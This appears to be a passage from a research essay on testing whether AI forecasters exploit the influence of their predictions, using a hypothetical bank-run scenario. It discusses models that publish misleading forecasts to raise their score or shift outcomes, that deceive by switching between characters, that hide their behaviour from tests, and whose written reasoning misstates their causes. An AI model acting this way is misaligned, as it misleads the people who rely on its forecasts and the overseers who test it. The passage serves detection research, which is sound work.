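| What developers tell the model | Consequence-blind | Honest | Score-pursuing | Bank-protecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will read the forecast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
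| f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p (Example 1) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| f(p) = 0.25 + 0.25p | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0 |
| f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.425 | 1 |
| Example 1 with an exponential score | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

With f(p) = 0.25 + 0.25p, depositors react half as strongly as in Example 1. Calming them improves the score less, so the score-pursuing model's prediction stays closer to the true probability.

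With f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, a pessimistic forecast prompts a regulator to support the bank. The honest forecast is still 0.40, but the bank-protecting model's forecast changes from 0 to 1. This version barely distinguishes an honest model from a score-seeking one, because their forecasts, 0.40 and 0.425, are close.

The exponential score does separate them. With k = 1, it gives a forecast p the score e^p(1 + y − p), where y is 1 if the bank fails and 0 otherwise. The expected score in Example 1 is then e^p(1.2 − 0.5p), which rises from 1.20 at a forecast of 0 to 1.90 at a forecast of 1. A score-pursuing model would therefore move its forecast from one end of the scale to the other. The other three would have no reason to change theirs.

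The developers should state the scoring rule without telling the model to maximise its score, because a model that then publishes 0 is only following instructions. They also need to check that the model can do the arithmetic, for example by asking it in a separate prompt which forecast would earn the best expected score. If the model gets this wrong, an answer of 0.40 in the main test is weak evidence that it isn't trying to maximise its score.

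Mentioning a reward may change a model's forecasts even when there is nothing to exploit. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pilot that could help measure this. Language models predict whether other models will answer questions correctly, and in one condition they also stake fictional money on each prediction. Their weights don't change, and their predictions can't affect the answers.

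Some developers already explain the scoring to a model, hoping to get better forecasts. Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* describes a training method for questions that take a long time to resolve. At each step the model predicts its own next forecast, and only the last forecast is scored against the actual outcome. The developers explain to the model why unbiased forecasting is its best strategy. They add that a model with other motivations, such as a preference for optimism, might behave differently. The explanation is most useful for a model that cares about its score, and such a model also has the most reason to publish 0 in Example 1 once it learns that depositors will read the forecast.

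### Fixing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues (2024) propose another way to infer a system's aims from its behaviour. Experimenters guarantee the outcome that the system's action would have caused, then see whether the system still takes the action. If it does something else, they infer that it originally acted to bring about that outcome.

Ward and colleagues describe an example in which a user who fears a heart attack asks GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency services. If the user adds that an ambulance is already on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They conclude that GPT-4 gave the first answer to get help to the user. In another example, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 stopped hinting once the user said "banana", but not when the user said "apple".

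The same method separates an honest forecaster from a score-pursuing one in Example 1. The honest model publishes 0.40, and the bank then fails with probability 0.40. If developers tell it that this probability will stay at 0.40 whatever it publishes, its forecast should stay the same. The score-pursuing model publishes 0, which leads to a probability of 0.20. If developers fix the probability at 0.20, a forecast of 0 has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 0.20. The model should then switch to 0.20, which would indicate that it had published 0 for the effect on depositors.

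The method can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a consequence-blind model publishes a 0.30 probability that a bank will fail, and the bank fails with probability 0.35. When developers tell the model that the probability is fixed at 0.35, it may change its forecast to 0.35 only because they have told it the answer. Ward and colleagues report a similar problem. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user claimed to know already how to make it. Applied naively, their definition implies that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, GPT-4 refused because the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

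The method fails to detect exploitation in Example 2. A score-pursuing model publishes 0.95, which makes 95% of the banks fail. If the failure rate were fixed at 0.95, that would still be the best forecast, so the model wouldn't change its forecast. Changing the scoring rule works better here, because the model would switch from 0.95 to 0.5 under the mirror image of the exponential score.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) used Ward and colleagues' definition of intention to build benchmarks and found that language models can show consistent intentions to cause helpful and harmless outcomes. This suggests the approach can work on more than a few selected conversations, although the benchmarks don't concern forecasts.

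### Whether adaptation through retraining counts

Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would choose its actions differently if they had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. A mouse that tries to go right therefore finds the cheese 70% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that knows about the change will go left.

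A thermostat does not adapt like this. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the definition covers the thermostat together with its design process, but not the thermostat alone. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learners the same way, because the learners' policies change only with retraining.

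Some trained policies adapt to changes they can observe. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent that had always found the coin at the far right kept running right even when the researchers put the coin in front of it. An agent trained with coins in many places went for the coin. A language model can respond to a wider range of changes because developers can describe them in words.

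Adaptation through retraining counts if the developers want to know whether a service will exploit its influence. A company that retrains its forecaster every night by a method that rewards influence may have a forecaster that exploits its influence within days, even if tonight's frozen model passes every test. Such adaptation does not count if the developers want to know whether the model's own reasoning produces a forecast, because the updates may be the whole cause.

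Kenton and colleagues describe a recommender that seems safe until one considers retraining. Its designers score it on the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than on actual clicks, so that it has no incentive to change what users want. But if they build the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change that model, and with it the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system may then be influencing users in a goal-directed way.

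### A paired test with experiments

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require an outcome map. Researchers tell a language model that they will try to do whatever it says, then ask it about something complicated they will do in future, such as which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. In the other half of the test, they ask the same question but say they will ignore the answer.

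A model that pursues accurate predictions should name simpler experiments when it expects the researchers to follow its answer than when it expects them to ignore it, because an answer they follow determines what the model will have to predict. The second case provides a baseline, since a model might name simple experiments just because researchers often run them.

But a difference between the two conditions could have an innocent explanation. If researchers will run whatever experiment the model names, every choice is self-fulfilling, so even an honest model must choose on some other basis. It may take the question as a request for advice and suggest a cheap experiment that is likely to work, or it may prefer one with a short description.

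A stricter version would offer the model two experiments that cost the same and are equally easy to describe, one with a nearly certain result and one with an uncertain result. A model giving good advice would usually recommend the uncertain one, because researchers learn little from a result they could have predicted. In half of the trials, the researchers could also tell the model that nobody will score its answer. A model that pursues a high score should favour the predictable experiment only when the researchers both follow and score its answer.

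This stricter version would need many answers. Suppose the model names the predictable experiment in 65% of 200 answers when the researchers follow and score its answers, and in 50% of 200 answers in each of the other three conditions. Even with these 800 answers, the excess of 15 percentage points would be just over twice its standard error.

Hubinger and colleagues meant the test for models that haven't been trained on such questions. They also warn that a deceptive model could hide its behaviour, so a harmless result can't rule out deception.

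### Coin tosses and steering

Nobody appears to have published results from the paired test, but Anthropic has run a close variant. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message to complete. The user says that a coin toss will decide Claude's task, with heads for a probability exercise and tails for a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

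The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of preferred and disliked tasks, swapping which side of the coin led to which task. Claude consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to its preferred task. The pre-trained model from which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side about 50%.

These completions are bad forecasts of a fair coin, and they err in the direction that would suit Claude if someone acted on them. But the experiment had no condition in which Claude learned that nobody would use its completion, so it can't show whether Claude chose the word for its effect. If Claude did, that would be closer to protecting the bank in Example 1 than to pursuing a score, because the bias favored an agreeable task rather than a predictable outcome.

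The 2022 experiment *Steering behaviour* tested OpenAI's InstructGPT models, early language models with extra training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction to choose between options A and B with equal probability. One option stood for a toxic or false statement and the other for a harmless one. Over more than 1,000 prompts, three of the four models favoured the harmless option, while the GPT-3 models without that extra training chose almost evenly.

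The experimenters first thought this showed that the models were looking ahead to the statement they would have to write, but later realised that a model might avoid the letter A because it stood next to offensive text in the prompt. They therefore planned to compare prompts that lead the model to repeat the whole statement with paired prompts for which the letter is enough. Only a model that looks ahead should avoid the letter more strongly when it expects to repeat the statement. The comparison would have tested whether a model influences its own later words, which is simpler than influencing readers.

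### Predicting a character who seeks influence

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, so when it answers 0 in Example 1, it may be predicting what a cunning forecaster would publish. The three-way test makes this explanation more plausible because its prompt sets out an outcome map and a scoring rule, so it looks like a puzzle with a clever answer.

Depositors read the same forecast either way, but the difference affects how developers could fix the problem. If the model is predicting a character, a different prompt might be enough to change which character it predicts. If the model pursues its score whatever character it plays, a new prompt may change only the style of its answers.

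A reader raised a related objection to the tests that Hubinger and colleagues proposed. The reader argued that predicting what an agent would say is not the same as being one, and that a hidden agent would give itself away by departing from accurate prediction to steer events towards a goal. The response was that the tests do mostly measure what kind of character a model is predicting, but that this is still worth knowing because a predictor that simulates a malign agent is dangerous too.

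Claude's coin tosses depart from accurate prediction in roughly the way that reader described, but Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for them:

- The underlying language model may have acquired the preferences of the Assistant, the character that it plays in conversations with users.
- It may have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like.
- Some of the Assistant's traits may have leaked into the other characters it writes, including the user.

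They conclude that observations like this one are weak evidence about where an AI system's goal-directed behaviour comes from. The result is, however, evidence against the view that a model trained as an assistant is still purely a text predictor, because the pre-trained model showed no such bias.

They also describe how a system could deceive people although none of its characters lies. Suppose a model can play Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the model for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it may learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Similarly, a forecaster could play a sincere optimist whenever depositors were going to read its answer, and a careful analyst otherwise. The system would exploit its influence by switching, even though neither character did so. The three-way test would detect that the forecast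 changed, but not that a switch between characters caused the change.

Evan Hubinger has suggested two ways to distinguish an agent from a model that predicts one. The first is to tell the model how others behave. In Example 1, developers could say that most AI forecasters in this position publish the honest figure of 0.40, and that depositors will react as before. A model that predicts a typical forecaster should move towards 0.40, while one that pursues its own score has no reason to. The method works only if the model believes what the developers tell it. An agent may also shift if it learns something from what others do, so the size of the shift is more useful for comparing models than for classifying a single model.

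The second test is to ask the model the same question many times. Suppose 1% of the forecasters that the model has learned to imitate would publish 0 and the rest would publish 0.40. A predictor that samples from all of them has a 95% chance of publishing 0 at least once in 300 answers. An agent should act like the same forecaster every time. The difference is less clear for models that write out their reasoning, because an agent's arithmetic may vary from one answer to the next.

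*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the researchers behind the prisoner's dilemma test for learners, considers running that test on language models. The difficulty is how to give the model its goal. If the goal is in the prompt, a failure may depend on the exact wording. The author preferred to train the model on the game with rewards for the present step only, and would regard it as a serious warning if the model then sacrificed present reward for future reward. But this training would change the model's weights, so the result would reflect the extra training as well as the original model.

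A commenter there also raised the problem of imitation. The reply suggested testing the model on material very unlike its training data, perhaps in an invented language, so that it couldn't copy how people behave in such games. The post reports no results. An invented language would make copying harder, but a capable model could still translate the problem and recognise it.

### What models write about their reasons

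Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may mention the prediction's influence on the outcome, but the reasons a model writes down may not be what caused its answer. Suppose a model in Example 1 writes that publishing 0 would improve its score, dismisses the idea as dishonest, and publishes 0 anyway. It may have acted on the idea it dismissed or chosen 0 for a reason it never wrote down, and a reader cannot tell which from the text alone.

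Changing the prompt provides better evidence. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for surprising behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently misled Gemma. The researchers also found cases in which a model's written reasoning did not reflect what drove its behaviour.

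The same approach works for the invented bank. Suppose a model writes that it is publishing 0 because the bank's accounts are sound. If it switches to 0.30 when developers say that nobody will read the forecast, the expectation of readers influenced its first answer, even though it never mentioned them in its reasoning. If a model instead writes that a forecast of 0 will calm depositors, but still gives 0 when its forecast will stay sealed, its stated reason probably made little difference.

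Asking a model directly how it would behave is less reliable. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as whether a number would be odd or even. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's after training on the same kind of data. This suggests that models have some access to facts about themselves that outsiders lack. But the models did not show this advantage on more complex tasks, including those with long answers.

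*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports more pessimistic results. A model's description of itself predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own, so these descriptions are mostly of AI assistants in general. Training a model on records of its own past behaviour made its self-predictions more accurate but also changed how it behaved. Training a forecaster to report how it uses its influence could therefore produce an accurate description of the model as it was before that training.

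### Disabling a representation of influence

Researchers can also look inside a model for a representation of its influence. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model believes people will act on its forecast. They would then

1. write many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether anyone will read the forecast;
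2. find a pattern of activations that distinguishes the two versions, and check that it also does so for hospitals and elections;
3. suppress the pattern while the model makes its forecast;
4. suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength for comparison, and check that the model can still answer ordinary questions about the bank.

If the model's belief that people will read its forecast affects its answer in Example 1, suppressing the pattern that represents this belief should move the forecast to 0.30. The forecast should move there whether the model was pursuing a better score and had published 0 or was honest and had published 0.40. The experiment would therefore show that the model uses a representation of its influence, but not whether it does so to improve its score or to forecast honestly.

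To test whether a model chooses its prediction to improve its score, researchers could instead suppress its representation of the expected score. The honest model should still publish 0.40. The score-pursuing model should no longer have a basis for publishing 0, though it's hard to predict what it would publish instead.

Reading activations without changing them may reveal little about causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that describe a model's activations, and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from the conversation alone. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. The researchers checked one tool's descriptions for statements that one caused the other, and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that changed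 the behaviour. They excluded tools that alter activations, so their result doesn't count against suppression experiments.

A model may also compensate for suppression. *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B a question about probability while pushing its activations towards the topic of body positions. The model began writing about body positions, then corrected itself and returned to the question. A forecasting model might similarly reread the prompt and recover the information that people will read its forecast, or it might hold that information in several places. If the forecast stays at 0 after suppression, researchers should check whether the model still has this information before concluding that it played no part.
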